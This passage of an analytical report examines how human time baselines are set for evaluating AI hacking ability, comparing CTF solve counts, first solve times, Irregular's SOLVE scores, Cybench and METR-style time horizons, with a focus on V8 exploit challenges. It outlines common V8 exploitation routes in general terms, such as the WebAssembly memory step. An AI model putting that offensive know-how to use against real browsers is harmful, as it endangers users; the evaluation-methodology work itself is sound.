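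Likewise, an AI system that gets the fix should be compared with people who also had it. In the invented example, an evaluator who gave an AI system the fix for a bug in a sandboxed V8 and compared it with the 100-hour figure would overstate the human equivalent of its work by a factor of 2.5. Comparing a system that had only the source code with a contestant who started from a regression test would instead understate the system's ability.

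"With the patch" is still not precise enough, because it doesn't specify whether solvers also had a script that triggers the bug. Lee and Brumley give AI systems the fix and a short description of the bug, but no such script. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran the changed code for all 41 bugs but produced a detectable fault for only 27, so a script would presumably have helped with some of the other 14. The human figure should therefore come from people without a script, but madStacks and irGeeks both had one. V8's developers often publish the test together with the fix, so an evaluator who hands over the complete change may unintentionally supply a trigger.

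Another problem with old challenges is that their solutions are now public. Groß's exploit for "roll a d8" has been online since 2018, and a current AI system may well have seen it in training. The PlaidCTF teams had only the fix and the test. Even if someone found their solve times, comparing them with an AI system's would be fair only if the system hadn't seen the exploit, which is hard to establish.

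An evaluator could also reproduce v8CTF's conditions by giving an AI system the deployed version of V8 and its full change history, and letting the system choose a bug. madStacks's 48 hours would be a relevant human baseline for that test, at least for the version of V8 that Google was running in autumn 2023. That time would be a poor baseline if the evaluator picked the bug, since madStacks might have needed far longer, or failed, on a fix chosen at random.

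## DownUnderCTF 2023: solve counts, solve times and expert scores compared

Solve counts and first solve times for "roll a d8" and Google's d8 no longer seem to be public. DownUnderCTF, which Australian university security societies organise, kept both for its 2023 contest and shared detailed figures with Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous hacking skills. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* (2025) compares the two measures across 16 challenges, both with each other and with a structured expert judgement of each challenge's difficulty.

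### The contest and the 16 challenges

Of the 2,073 teams that registered, 1,424 solved at least one challenge. DownUnderCTF's *2023 CTF Statistics* (2023) reports almost 4,300 registered users, about two per team. The best team solved 63 of the 68 challenges, and 199 teams solved exactly one.

The field was very mixed. The organisers mainly want to train newcomers, and only Australian students can win prizes. But CTFtime (2023) lists Dutch, Italian and Canadian national squads in third to fifth place, and r3kapig, whose player was the second to solve Google's d8, in twelfth. Plaid Parliament of Pwning, the team that runs PlaidCTF, came 64th, probably because few of its members played.

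Irregular chose 16 challenges in exploitation, reverse engineering, web security and cryptography, from easy to very hard. All came from the first of two release rounds, so players could start on any of them when the contest opened. This avoids a common problem with first solve times, which is having to find out when each challenge was released.

DownUnderCTF also logged wrong flags. One team made 679 submissions, while 125 teams made only one. The log is not a reliable record of failed attempts at exploitation challenges, because players usually see the flag only after their exploit works, so those who fail have nothing to submit. The top team submitted flags for 63 challenges and solved all of them. It may have spent hours on the other five, but the log would not show it.

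### How SOLVE scores a challenge

SOLVE stands for "Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits". A judge who knows the bug and the intended solution rates a challenge on four components, each from 0 to 10:

| Component | What the judge considers |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complicated and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw is, how many types of flaw there are, and how widely they spread through the code |
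| Exploit development | How complicated the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how much work it takes to deliver |
| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge a solver needs beyond general hacking skill |

The overall score also runs from 0 to 10. Irregular suggests that a newcomer can usually solve challenges scored below 4, an experienced researcher those from 4 to 6.9, and an expert those from 7 to 8.9. Anything higher usually requires top specialists.

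The formula that combines the components is a "smooth maximum", which gives a result close to the highest of them. The reasoning is that a challenge with simple code and a fiendish exploit is still hard, and an average would hide that. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which extends the system to whole cyber operations, gives a formula of this type. For n scores c1 to cn, it is:

    combined score = ln(e^c1 + ... + e^cn − (n − 1))

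Scores of 3.0 and 1.9 combine to 3.2, and two scores of 3.0 combine to 3.7. The original SOLVE uses its own variation, but under any near-maximum rule, one misjudged component can badly distort the whole score. Suppose two judges give a V8 challenge 9 and 6 for expert knowledge, and both give it 5 on the other three components. Under the formula above, their totals are 9.1, which describes a task for top specialists, and 6.7, which describes a task for an experienced researcher. A plain average would have given 6.0 and 5.25.

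### What the four fits mean

Irregular fitted straight lines to pairs of measures, after taking logarithms of the solve counts and first solve times. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that the line accounts for, so it would be 1 if every challenge lay exactly on the line. The last column below shows how uncertain each value is with only 16 challenges, using a standard approximation for a 95% confidence interval:

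| Measures compared | R² | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Solve count and first solve time | 0.88 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| SOLVE score and solve count | 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| SOLVE score and authors' label | 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| SOLVE score and first solve time | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.90 |

All four relationships are strong, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.83 and 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that expert judgement predicts solve counts better than solve times.

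An R² of 0.72 also leaves large errors in predictions of hours. If first solve times typically lie within a factor of 6 of their middle value, predictions from SOLVE scores would typically be off by a factor of about 2.6, so a prediction of 5 hours would mean roughly 2 to 13 hours. Predictions from solve counts would be off by a factor of about 1.9. Both are accurate enough to tell an easy challenge from a hard one, but not to give a precise human baseline.

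Solve count and first solve time would agree to some extent even if individual solve times were unrelated to difficulty, because the earliest of many solves tends to come sooner than the earliest of a few. If N teams solve a challenge, each at a random moment in the 48 hours, the first solve comes after 48 / (N + 1) hours on average. That is 24 hours with one solver, 8 hours with five and under half an hour with 100. The value of 0.88 is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the two measures were independent.

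Irregular treats an R² of 0.88 as a baseline that no predictor of difficulty should be expected to beat, but a perfect measure of difficulty could in principle do better. Suppose solve count and first solve time both reflect difficulty, each with its own random error of the same size. A comparison between them is affected by both errors, while a comparison between a perfect measure and either one is affected by only one error and would give an R² of about 0.94. But the two measures can also share errors. A challenge that most teams skip will tend to have both few solves and a late first solve, which raises the agreement between the measures without making either a better measure of difficulty.

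The published values also suggest that SOLVE predicts first solve times only because it predicts solve counts. In that case, the expected R² would be 0.83 × 0.88, or 0.73, and Irregular found 0.72. First solve time must reflect something that solve count doesn't, such as how soon the best specialist started, but the judges' scores apparently didn't capture it.

Irregular converted the authors' difficulty labels to numbers, with "beginner" as 1, "easy" as 2, "medium" as 3 and "hard" as 4. It calls SOLVE comparable to the labels as a predictor, but none of its four fits compares the labels with solve counts. Given the other values, the R² for that comparison could be anywhere from 0.39 to nearly 1, so a one-word label may have predicted solve counts as well as the full questionnaire did. Unlike a label, SOLVE also shows where the difficulty lies. Irregular doesn't mention whether its judges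 had seen the labels or the contest results before they scored the challenges. If they had, that could have raised the agreement.

### The challenge that nobody solved

One of the 16 challenges had no solves. Zero has no logarithm, so Irregular added one to every solve count. It also set that challenge's missing first solve time to 48 hours, the length of the contest.

Both choices are reasonable but somewhat arbitrary. Adding one makes the gap between no solves and one solve a factor of 2, the same as between one solve and three, whereas adding 0.1 would make the first gap a factor of 11. The 48 hours are the shortest time an unsolved challenge could have taken, so a challenge that somebody would have finished an hour after the contest closed gets the same value as one that would have taken a year.

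With 16 points, a single challenge at the edge of the graph can change R² a good deal. In an invented example, 15 solved challenges have an average SOLVE score of 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Their first solve times centre on one hour and typically lie within a factor of 5 of it, and R² is 0.64. Adding an unsolved challenge gives these values:

| SOLVE score of the unsolved challenge | R² if its time is set to 48 hours | R² if its time is set to 480 hours |
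|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

If the judges rated the unsolved challenge as very hard, including it improves the fit, and the exact time assigned to it hardly matters. If they rated it as average, including it makes the fit much worse, and assigning it 48 hours understates the disagreement. Statistical methods for censored data remove the need to pick an exact time by treating it as "more than 48 hours".

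Irregular's two conventions together also match the formula for random finishing times, 48 / (N + 1). With no solvers, the formula gives 48 hours, so the unsolved challenge falls exactly on the line it predicts. This probably improves the fit between solve count and first solve time.

### The outlier "vrooom vroom"

The challenges pyny, 0day blog and vrooom vroom were clear outliers in Irregular's comparison. Vrooom vroom was probably the contest's V8 challenge, since its name imitates the sound of an engine. If so, one of the study's worst predictions was for a V8 challenge. Irregular says the outliers' scores were much higher or lower than expected, partly because of limitations in SOLVE, but doesn't specify in its discussion whether each score was higher or lower.

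A judge using SOLVE could easily score a V8 challenge too high. The guidelines treat a large amount of code as a source of difficulty, and V8 is enormous, but a contestant with a patch knows where to look. The judge may also count several exploitation techniques that practised players hardly have to think about. According to *Exploiting V8 at openECSC*, most V8 exploits follow a common pattern once the player can cause the initial memory corruption.

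Regular DownUnderCTF players could also have practised on the 2020 contest's V8 challenge, which came with a patch and a debugging build of d8. In *ductf2020 pwn-or-web v8 challenge*, seb-sec (2020) recommended it to people starting to learn about JavaScript engines.

An unintended solution would have a similar effect, because SOLVE's judges base their scores on the intended one. VulnByDefault CTF labelled one of its V8 challenges "medium", but the write-up *JITstream* reports that the actual solution was easier than the one the organisers apparently intended.

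A score can also be too low. Someone who knows V8 well may give a challenge a moderate score because the planted bug looks simple and the exploit routine. But most teams at a contest for newcomers have nobody with that knowledge, and 48 hours is a short time to learn how a JavaScript engine works. SOLVE's component for expert knowledge should account for this, but the judge has to guess how rare the knowledge is among the players.

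Solve counts and first solve times together could help separate these explanations. If the first solve came early, many solves would suggest that the judges had overrated the challenge, while few solves would fit a challenge that specialists found manageable and other teams avoided. In the second case, a SOLVE score could be too low for the solve count and too high for the first solve time, so changing the score could not correct both errors.

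### Expert judgement or solve data

Irregular's main argument for expert judgement is that it takes fewer resources than collecting solve data. To get solve data for a new challenge, evaluators must hold a competition with enough players, whereas a judge only needs to study the challenge. DownUnderCTF's *Infra Writeup 2023* (2023) gives the cloud bill as 875.79 Australian dollars, or about $13 per challenge, but the players' time is worth far more. If registered users played for five hours on average, they did over 21,000 hours of unpaid work. Holding a contest also makes the challenge, and soon its solutions, public.

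For an old challenge, the advantage may be reversed. Players have already attempted it and the solve count may be easy to look up, while a judge still has to learn the bug and its solution. For a V8 challenge, that could take an expert much of a day.

Expert judgement is also subjective. Irregular acknowledges that experts may disagree and that, in practice, judges rate a challenge by comparing it with others they know. SOLVE+ includes a written description of each score, and Irregular has colleagues review the scores before using a new scenario, but the company still calls the scale subjective. Neither article reports how much two judges typically differ on the same challenge. That figure would be at least as useful as the R² values, especially since one component can dominate the total.

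Slow servers could add error to solve times at DownUnderCTF, where some challenges started a separate server for each team. A three-minute wait adds 60% to a five-minute solve but only 0.5% to a ten-hour one, so on a logarithmic scale it matters mostly for easy challenges. For hard ones, the number of teams with a suitable specialist is probably a much larger source of error.

The main reason to want a score like SOLVE is that it could put challenges from different contests on one scale, however strong the competitors were. Irregular's study doesn't test this, because all 16 challenges came from the same contest. Judges who compare new challenges with familiar ones might also score them differently depending on which contests they know. SOLVE can't be applied to a bug alone, because Irregular requires a complete challenge, including what the solver receives and has to achieve. "V8 exploit,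 48 hours" is an inadequate label for much the same reason, since it leaves out those details. The score is a number from 0 to 10, so evaluators who want hours still need experts' estimates or timed attempts.

For V8, the wide difficulty range of the 16 challenges is a more serious limitation than their number. They ran from easy exercises to a challenge that no team solved, and a high R² is much easier to get over a wide range than a narrow one. If prediction errors stayed the same size but the spread of SOLVE scores were halved, the R² between SOLVE score and solve count would fall from 0.83 to 0.55. With a quarter of the spread, it would fall to 0.23. The real drop could be larger, since a difference of one or two teams matters more when a challenge has few solves.

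Most V8 challenges are hard, so an evaluator ranking them works within a narrow range of difficulty. If the 16 SOLVE scores had a standard deviation of 2, a challenge that scored one point higher than another would have fewer solves about 78% of the time. With a half-point difference, that falls to 65%.

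## Cybench and the studies that timed experts

Cybench, a collection of CTF tasks for testing AI systems, took its human times from competition records in 2024. Another estimate of AI hacking ability then used Cybench's first solve times as reference points. After that, researchers began to collect times from experts.

### A benchmark rated by first solve times

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from four competitions held from 2022 to 2024 and rated each one by its first solve time. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each task comes with a script that solves it, so evaluators know it is solvable even if no AI system has solved it.

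Many of the tasks are small compared with V8. MOTP, for example, consists of a handful of files. The supplied files reveal a login, and a mistake in how the program compares values lets an attacker skip the one-time password.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight AI models. Without hints, none of them solved a task whose first solve had taken more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. These first results supported using first solve times to measure difficulty, since the times separated the tasks that AI systems of 2024 could do from those they couldn't, at least across such a wide range.

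The times come from fields of very different sizes, according to Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), the project's web page:

| Competition | Tasks in Cybench | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 |
| HKCert | 2 | more than 500 |

The fastest of 4,493 teams will usually beat the fastest of 500, so a task first solved in ten minutes at HackTheBox may well be harder than one first solved in ten minutes at HKCert, though Cybench rates them as equally difficult.

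### Peters's six-minute horizon

In July 2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer, published *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. He borrowed a method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR expresses a system's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that the system completes half the time. The method needs a human time for every task and a record of which tasks the system solved. It then fits a curve, which in terms of the human time t is:

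    P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − ln t)))

Here θ stands for the system's ability, and a determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when ln t equals θ, so the horizon is e^θ.

Peters used 552 tasks from five collections. The 362 terminal commands among them take a person from about a second to four minutes, and he estimated their times from a sample he had done or judged himself. Cybench was the only collection with recorded human times, and he kept nearly all its first solve times unchanged. He then used Cybench tasks as reference points when he and an AI model estimated times for 150 challenges from student competitions, so the human times for all 190 CTF tasks depended on 40 first solves.

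He had hoped to use competitions' submission logs, but most old competition sites were missing or inaccessible, and the people who had compiled the CTF collections didn't answer his requests.

Peters estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best AI systems of mid-2025, while METR had found about an hour for software engineering. A reader objected that a first solve time is the fastest team's time, not the time a typical expert would need. Peters agreed and said this could be a significant reason for his low result, because first solve times were his main reference for the other CTF tasks.

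If every CTF time were too short by the same factor, the horizon for CTF tasks alone would also be too short by that factor, because the whole curve would shift along the time axis. For this to explain the entire gap with METR, a typical expert would have to take ten times as long as the fastest team. That is believable for the easiest tasks, where one team finishes in two minutes and a competent person might spend 20 reading the files and setting up. It is much harder to believe for Cybench's hardest task, which would take a typical expert 249 hours, or about six working weeks. But a six-minute horizon depends mostly on short tasks, where the difference between the fastest team and a typical expert is probably largest.

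The low result may have other causes too. Peters gave each system one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls. He also suggested that AI systems may be less suited to exploitation than to programming, because one wrong step can ruin an exploit without showing what went wrong.

### Who timed whom

In a later update, Peters announced that he and Jack Payne would extend the study. They planned to pay a security professional for time estimates and reconcile these with first solve times where any existed. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, published the new study in 2026. Peters explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that grants for his own work led to the non-profit's formation.

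Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks, according to Jack Clark in *Import AI 452*. The study covered the five collections that Peters had used and two sets of real vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. Lyptus Research advertised the work as *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*. According to the job board's AI-written summary, it paid up to $100 an hour for at least 6 to 12 hours, or 30 or more hours for people whose skills were a strong match, and recruits would get tasks that suited them, in fields from cryptography to memory-safety bugs.

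These terms limit how many tasks the experts could have timed. If all ten worked 30 hours, that would total 300 hours, enough for one attempt at each of 50 six-hour tasks. Many of the times for longer tasks are therefore probably estimates that experts made or checked without doing the task. Clark doesn't report how many tasks the experts attempted or how often they succeeded.

The best AI systems in the study had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, about 30 times what Peters had found less than a year earlier. Progress in AI explains only part of this increase. The study found that horizons double every 5.7 months, so a horizon of 3.2 hours in February 2026 implies a little over an hour in June 2025. Peters found six minutes for systems of that period, less than a tenth as long. The newest systems were above the trend, so the real discrepancy may be somewhat smaller, but most of it must come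 from changes in method.

Two likely causes are longer human times and the larger budgets of tokens (units of text) that Lyptus gave the AI systems. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. Lyptus has put its data on GitHub, so anyone can compare its times for Cybench tasks with the first solve times. If the ratio between them is about the same for easy and hard tasks, a single correction factor would be enough, but if it shrinks as tasks get longer, evaluators would need a different correction for each level of difficulty.

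The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own collection of hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. It doesn't give the number of experts, their working conditions or their success rate. Only six tasks are rated at eight hours or more, the longest at 12 hours, and AISI has few measured times for those six. The human times are therefore least certain where AISI most needs them to tell the strongest systems apart. This matters more now than it did in 2024 because two recent AI systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all the longest tasks even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

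More detail is available on METR's rules, which Tadepalli (2026) summarises in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. METR recruits mainly through its staff's professional networks. Recruits need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a test in their field. On average they have about five years' experience. They work in the same software environment as the AI systems, with the same instructions, while METR records the session. They may use the web, but for most tasks they may not use AI.

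METR pays the experts it times $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time. METR says this pay structure pushes the times towards a lower bound. Like Cybench's times, METR's are therefore skewed towards fast workers, but they come from a few paid individuals, while a Cybench time comes from the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams.

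HCAST, one of METR's main collections, has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. People succeeded in 61% of attempts, and 110 of the tasks had at least one success. For a task with no successes, METR uses an estimate of its length from the task's creator or someone else who knows it. In METR's current collection, which includes many HCAST tasks, 31 tasks have an estimated length of eight hours or more, and METR has measured times for only five of them.

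### Failures that drop out of the average

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Successful attempts of 2 and 8 hours, for example, give 4 hours. This suits working times, which tend to differ by multiples, because one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the result. But METR excludes the 39% of attempts that failed, and acknowledges that this makes tasks look shorter.

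Suppose five specialists try to exploit a V8 bug. Three succeed after 4, 6 and 9 hours, and two are still working when the study stops them after 10. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 6 hours. If the other two would have needed 20 and 40 hours, the geometric mean for all five would be 11.2 hours.

The bias grows as the time limit gets tighter. The next table is for an invented task that takes a typical specialist 10 hours, with individual times usually within a factor of 3 of that. It assumes that people fail only by running out of time:

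| Time limit | Share who finish | Recorded length (successes only) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 90% | 8.0 hours |
| 16 hours | 67% | 5.5 hours |
| 8 hours | 42% | 3.6 hours |
| 4 hours | 20% | 2.2 hours |

With an eight-hour limit, about as long as most people will work in one session, the study would record this ten-hour task as taking 3.6 hours and could rank it below a five-hour task that nearly everyone finishes. Evaluators could at least show readers which recorded lengths to doubt by also publishing the share of people who finished.

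In the example with five specialists, the median is 9 hours whether the two slowest would have needed 20 hours or 200, so an evaluator can report the median without guessing their times. This works only if more than half of the attempts succeed and the people who failed worked for longer than the median before stopping. The method also requires several people per task, and these studies have few or no measured times for most long tasks.

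A recruit may also give up after an hour, perhaps because easier paid work is available, and the evaluator then learns only that the task would have taken that person longer. Another might lack knowledge that no amount of extra time would supply. Counting both as slow successes would overstate their ability, and leaving them out makes the task look easier than it is.

### Estimated and measured hours

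Because so many of the longest tasks have only estimated lengths, it matters how good experts are at estimating. One check comes from outside security. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, built a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with time estimates from experienced professionals. For 96 of these, they asked other experts to do the work from scratch. The estimates averaged 1.70 hours and the measured times 1.37, so the estimates were 24% too long. (The paper gives the error as 33%, but that compares the measured times with the average estimate for all 480 tasks, 1.82 hours.)

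An error of 24% is small compared with the others in this field. But it is an average, so the errors on individual tasks could be large, and these tasks were short.

A 2025 study by METR shows what can happen with longer ones. In that study, 16 experienced open-source developers forecast how long 246 pieces of work on their own projects would take, and then did them. Tadepalli gives the distribution of both sets of times:

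| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter took at most | 1.0 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Median | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 90% took at most | 4.0 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Longest | 6.0 hours | 10.0 hours |

The developers overestimated how long the typical job would take by about as much as the APEX-Agents experts did, but they failed to foresee the longest jobs. Jobs of more than four hours made up 9% of total working time in their forecasts and 32% in reality. Developers could use AI on about half the jobs, which complicates the comparison a little.

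Exploit development probably has more of these surprises than ordinary programming, as madStacks's dead ends suggest. An expert who estimates hours from a finished solution sees the path that worked and has to guess how long a solver would spend on paths that didn't. Estimates for V8 tasks could therefore be too short, despite the tendency to overestimate how long shorter tasks take.

Evaluators sometimes ask AI models for estimates instead. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro predict how long Cybench tasks would take a human expert. The two models put the tasks in roughly the right order, but their times were consistently longer than the first solve times. Liu and colleagues count this as overestimation, but accurate estimates would also be longer if typical experts are slower than the fastest team. Deciding between these explanations requires measured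 expert times.

### What a timed attempt adds, and what it costs

Timing people helps mainly because the evaluator knows when they started. At Google CTF 2022, the second solver of d8 slept and spent a day on another challenge before working on d8, and a timed study would not have counted those hours. The evaluator also knows that one person did all the work.

A recorded session also shows how people spent their time, so the evaluator can subtract delays such as the OmniTmizer contestant's trouble with a file permission. The evaluator can give people the same fix, test script and build of V8 as the AI system, which isn't possible for a contest that is already over.

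Timing people is also a good way to find faulty tasks. Vidgen and colleagues found a minor problem in 10% of the tasks their experts repeated. On a CTF scoreboard, a faulty challenge may look the same as a very hard one.

Costs rise quickly with task length. Suppose an evaluator wants three specialists to attempt each of ten V8 tasks, at 40 hours per attempt. That comes to 1,200 hours, or $120,000 at $100 an hour. If each recruit were willing to give only 30 hours, the evaluator would need 40 recruits, and none would have enough time for a single task.

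Forty V8 specialists would also be hard to find. People with more general skills can't simply replace them, because they may not finish the tasks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that neither novices nor fairly advanced technical users could solve harder CTF tasks, even with 2025 chatbots. A timing study with such recruits would produce many failures and few completion times to average.

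The pay may not attract the right people either. The first v8CTF exploit earned $10,000 for about 48 hours of work. That is about $208 an hour, twice the top rate that Lyptus advertised, so a specialist with a promising bug has a good financial reason to submit it to Google instead. A contractor on a flat hourly rate also has little reason to hurry or to persist with a task that is going badly, unlike a CTF player with a place in the finals at stake. METR's bonuses partly address this, but they also favour fast workers.

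Small samples add another error, so one expert's time is only a rough baseline even under perfect conditions. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of how novices learn from CTFs, beginners took 3.0 hours on average to solve the CorpoFeed challenge and experts took 0.62. The experts' times had a standard deviation of 0.53 hours, almost as large as their average. If specialists' times on a V8 task are typically within a factor of 3 of the median, a single time will typically be off by about that factor. Taking the geometric mean would reduce the typical error to a factor of 2.2 with two people and 1.6 with five.

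### From general CTF tasks to V8

None of these studies reports expert times for V8 tasks. Lyptus looked for people who could work on memory-safety bugs, and CyberGym contains real memory-safety bugs. But CyberGym's tasks require an input that triggers a bug, while a V8 contestant usually also has to exploit the bug to run code.

The ratio of expert time to first solve time on other CTF tasks, such as Cybench's, probably doesn't hold for V8 challenges, so multiplying V8 first solve times by it is unlikely to give an accurate estimate of expert hours. When thousands of teams open an easy task at once, the first solve time is close to the fastest possible working time, so a typical expert will take longer. The few people able to solve a V8 challenge may not start for many hours, so its first solve time can be longer than the time they spent working on it.

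Suppose that experts take three times as long as the first team on ordinary CTF tasks, and that the first solve of a V8 challenge came 12 hours after its release. Applying the ratio would give an estimate of 36 expert hours. If the solver started eight hours after the release and worked alone, the working time was four hours, and the estimate would be nine times as long.

Liu and colleagues combined AI systems' results from several benchmarks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. On METR's tasks, this difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. They used this relationship to predict human times for Cybench. For 92% of the tasks, the prediction was between half and twice the first solve time, although R² was only 0.45.

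The predictions came from METR's expert times and were close to the times of the fastest teams, but this agreement doesn't settle the objection to Peters's study. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no AI system solved. Some of those tasks may have had short first solve times despite being very hard for AI, and including them could have shown that the predictions were too long. Two errors could also have cancelled out. If experts need longer than the fastest team, and AI systems are better at CTF tasks than at software tasks of the same human length, the predictions would still match the first solve times.

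For V8, the same method would assume that tasks of equal human length are equally hard for AI, whether or not they involve a JavaScript engine. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI is unusually good at V8 exploits can't start from that assumption, because if an AI system solved V8 tasks easily, the method would assign them short human times and the system's results would look ordinary.

Any transfer to V8 also requires deciding who counts as an expert. *Exploiting V8 at openECSC* comes from someone who knew Chrome's flaws well but was new to full V8 exploits. A table of human times would list that person and Zellic's well-practised researchers alike as "experts", though their hours on the same bug could differ several times over. A V8 baseline should therefore give the solvers' experience with V8 itself, since years in security are a poor substitute.

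Task length is also a problem. METR's longest measured task takes 18.5 hours, and AISI's longest task of any kind takes 12. The 48 hours for the first v8CTF exploit are well beyond both, even allowing for sleep. An evaluator would therefore have to assume that the patterns these studies found also hold for V8 tasks two or three times as long.

A small study could test some of these assumptions without running a full baseline. It would time a few specialists on a V8 challenge whose first solve time is on record, such as the one from openECSC in 2024, if the organisers can supply the release time. The recruits should not have read the write-ups, which rules out some of the people best qualified to take part.

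## How practice, write-ups and AI help changed solve data from 2018 to 2026

Since at least 2019, contests have set much the same exercise, in which the organisers plant a small bug in V8 and hand out the patch and a build of d8. Few V8 specialists have not read write-ups of these challenges, partly because many people learn V8 exploitation from them. The players have changed more than the exercise, because they have more to read and more chances to practise, and by 2026 many used AI for some of the work.

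### The same exercise from 2019 to 2026

The best-known early example is oob-v8, from StarCTF 2019. The OmniTmizer contestant cites it to explain what a planted bug is, and the browser chapter of the study notes *Cybersecurity Notes* starts with it. Its solve count doesn't seem to be public, but several write-ups explain it. farazsth98 (2019) found that none of the existing ones covered everything readers needed, so he wrote one for people who had never exploited a browser.

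OmniTmizer followed at Pwn2Win in May 2020. CTFtime (2020) lists 401 teams, of which 270 finished with only 50 points. *2020 Pwn2Win OmniTmizer Challenge* reports that three teams had solved OmniTmizer before its writer did, so it had at least four solves. He concluded that some of the usual top ten teams had been unable to solve it by then, though they may not have tried. Pwn2Win's organisers kept the flag submissions in a public GitHub repository, and *2020submissions* is a copy of it, so the final count and solve times may still be recoverable.

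Another V8 challenge with a planted bug that year, at 0CTF/TCTF, had 29 solves. *0CTF TCTF 2020 Chromium series challenge* (2020), a write-up by the challenge's author, explains why. The patch removed two checks, which let players keep using memory that V8 had already freed. Because d8 used the standard Linux memory allocator, players could apply tricks they knew from years of ordinary CTF challenges. The author thought these tricks and some basic V8 knowledge were enough to solve the challenge, and wasn't surprised that it ended up worth the fewest points in its category.

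A harder version put nearly the same bug in the full browser, where players also had to escape Chrome's sandbox. Only two teams solved it, compared with 29 for the d8 version. Seven teams had solved the sandbox escape as a separate challenge, so the escape alone doesn't explain the drop. Chrome manages the relevant memory with a different, hardened allocator, which the author calls the most difficult part of the full version. The d8 version therefore got 29 solves largely because d8 happened to resemble something CTF players had already practised.

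The picoCTF 2021 series was for beginners. CTFtime lists Kit Engine at 200 points and Download Horsepower at 350. Kit Engine's patch adds a function that runs whatever machine code the player supplies, so solving it takes hardly any V8 exploitation, and players mainly learn how to write the code as floating-point numbers. Its server script credits the V8 challenge from DownUnderCTF 2020. In autumn 2024, sinamhdv published nine planted-bug challenges as a course on pwn.college. The course has no closing date, so even a full count of its solves couldn't be compared with a weekend contest's.

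The most recent example is MIP, from the on-site finals of ZeroDays CTF in Dublin in March 2026. More than 150 teams took part, according to *ZeroDays CTF Finals 2026 Writeups* (tlsbollei, 2026). Nine solved MIP and four solved a revised version, MIP revenge.

| Contest | V8 challenge | Teams in the contest | Solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCTF 2019 | oob-v8 | Not found | Not found |
| Pwn2Win 2020 | OmniTmizer | 401 | At least 4 |
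| 0CTF/TCTF 2020 | Chromium RCE | Not found | 29 |
| openECSC 2024 | Baby array.xor | Not found | 6 |
| ZeroDays finals 2026 | MIP | More than 150 | 9 |
| ZeroDays finals 2026 | MIP revenge | More than 150 | 4 |

These counts show no trend. The highest is from 2020, and the counts from that year's two contests may differ by a factor of seven. A difference that large could easily hide six years of gradual change.

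The two MIP counts show why small differences in solve counts deserve little weight. tlsbollei got the MIP revenge flag with exactly the same exploit, so the second challenge took that team no extra work, yet fewer than half as many teams solved it. The revision removed some helper functions, and up to five of the original nine solves may have depended on them. The organisers may also have released it late, when teams were busy elsewhere.

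### What players no longer have to invent

Write-ups of old challenges mostly help after the player has corrupted some memory, because the rest of a V8 exploit usually follows the common pattern that *Exploiting V8 at openECSC* describes. The OmniTmizer exploit of 2020 and the MIP exploit of 2026 both finish by placing code in memory that V8 sets aside for compiled WebAssembly. The OmniTmizer author called this the standard easiest trick, and tlsbollei calls it "the classic route".

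Before anyone had published such a route, players had to search for one without knowing that it existed. They spent much of that time on ideas that failed, and those who gave up couldn't tell whether the next idea would have worked. A player who has read the write-ups knows the route and has code to adapt. The remaining work is debugging rather than research, as when tlsbollei had to find several memory positions in the MIP build by experiment. A solve from 2018 and one from 2024 can therefore measure different skills even if the bugs are equally subtle.

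The year of a contest only roughly indicates how much practice its players had. The openECSC player, for example, was new to full V8 exploits in 2024, five years after oob-v8.

V8's defences, by contrast, make exploits harder. The V8 sandbox adds a stage to the exploit, and a protection for WebAssembly memory is meant to block the usual final step. The effect has been large outside contests, where the first v8CTF winner spent a long time looking for a way out of the sandbox.

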